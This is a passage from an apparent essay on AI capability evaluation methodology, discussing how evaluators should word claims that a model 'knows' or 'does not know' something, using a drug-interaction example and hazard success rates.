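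The account applies less clearly to the enzyme's name. "Look for interactions between these drugs" would get the model to try. "Think about the enzyme that clears B" would too, but it also supplies part of the solution, and success with that much help may not count as a capability to find the interaction. The evaluator could separate the effect of setting the task from the effect of supplying information by adding a row for the plain instruction to look for interactions. If correct warnings rose from 35% to nearly 92%, with few false ones, the model had mainly needed the right task. If they stayed near 35%, it had needed the information in the hint.

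The word "reliably" also makes the account unsuitable for some hazard claims. On this account, a model that produces a dangerous answer once in 50 attempts lacks the capability, but a user who can recognise the right answer may need only one success. In such cases, the evaluator should report the success rate and the number of attempts rather than write that the model "lacks the capability", even if the philosophical definition would permit it.

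It seems reasonable to keep "knows" for results that don't depend much on the condition. A report that a model knows the capital of France won't mislead anyone if the model answers correctly however the question is worded, rejects wrong answers, and uses the fact when it plans a trip. When the rows of the table differ as much as they do for drugs A and B, the condition has to be in the same sentence as the verb, because other people will quote that sentence without the table. An evaluator who prefers "knows" can write that the model "knows about the interaction when the prompt names the enzyme, but rarely uses it in care plans".

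Saying that a model "does not know" a consequence requires more caution than saying that it "knows" it, because a prompt nobody has tried might still elicit the answer. A few good replies, with proper controls, can establish that the model is able to give it. In most reports, the evidence for a negative result supports only "did not state, under the conditions we tested".
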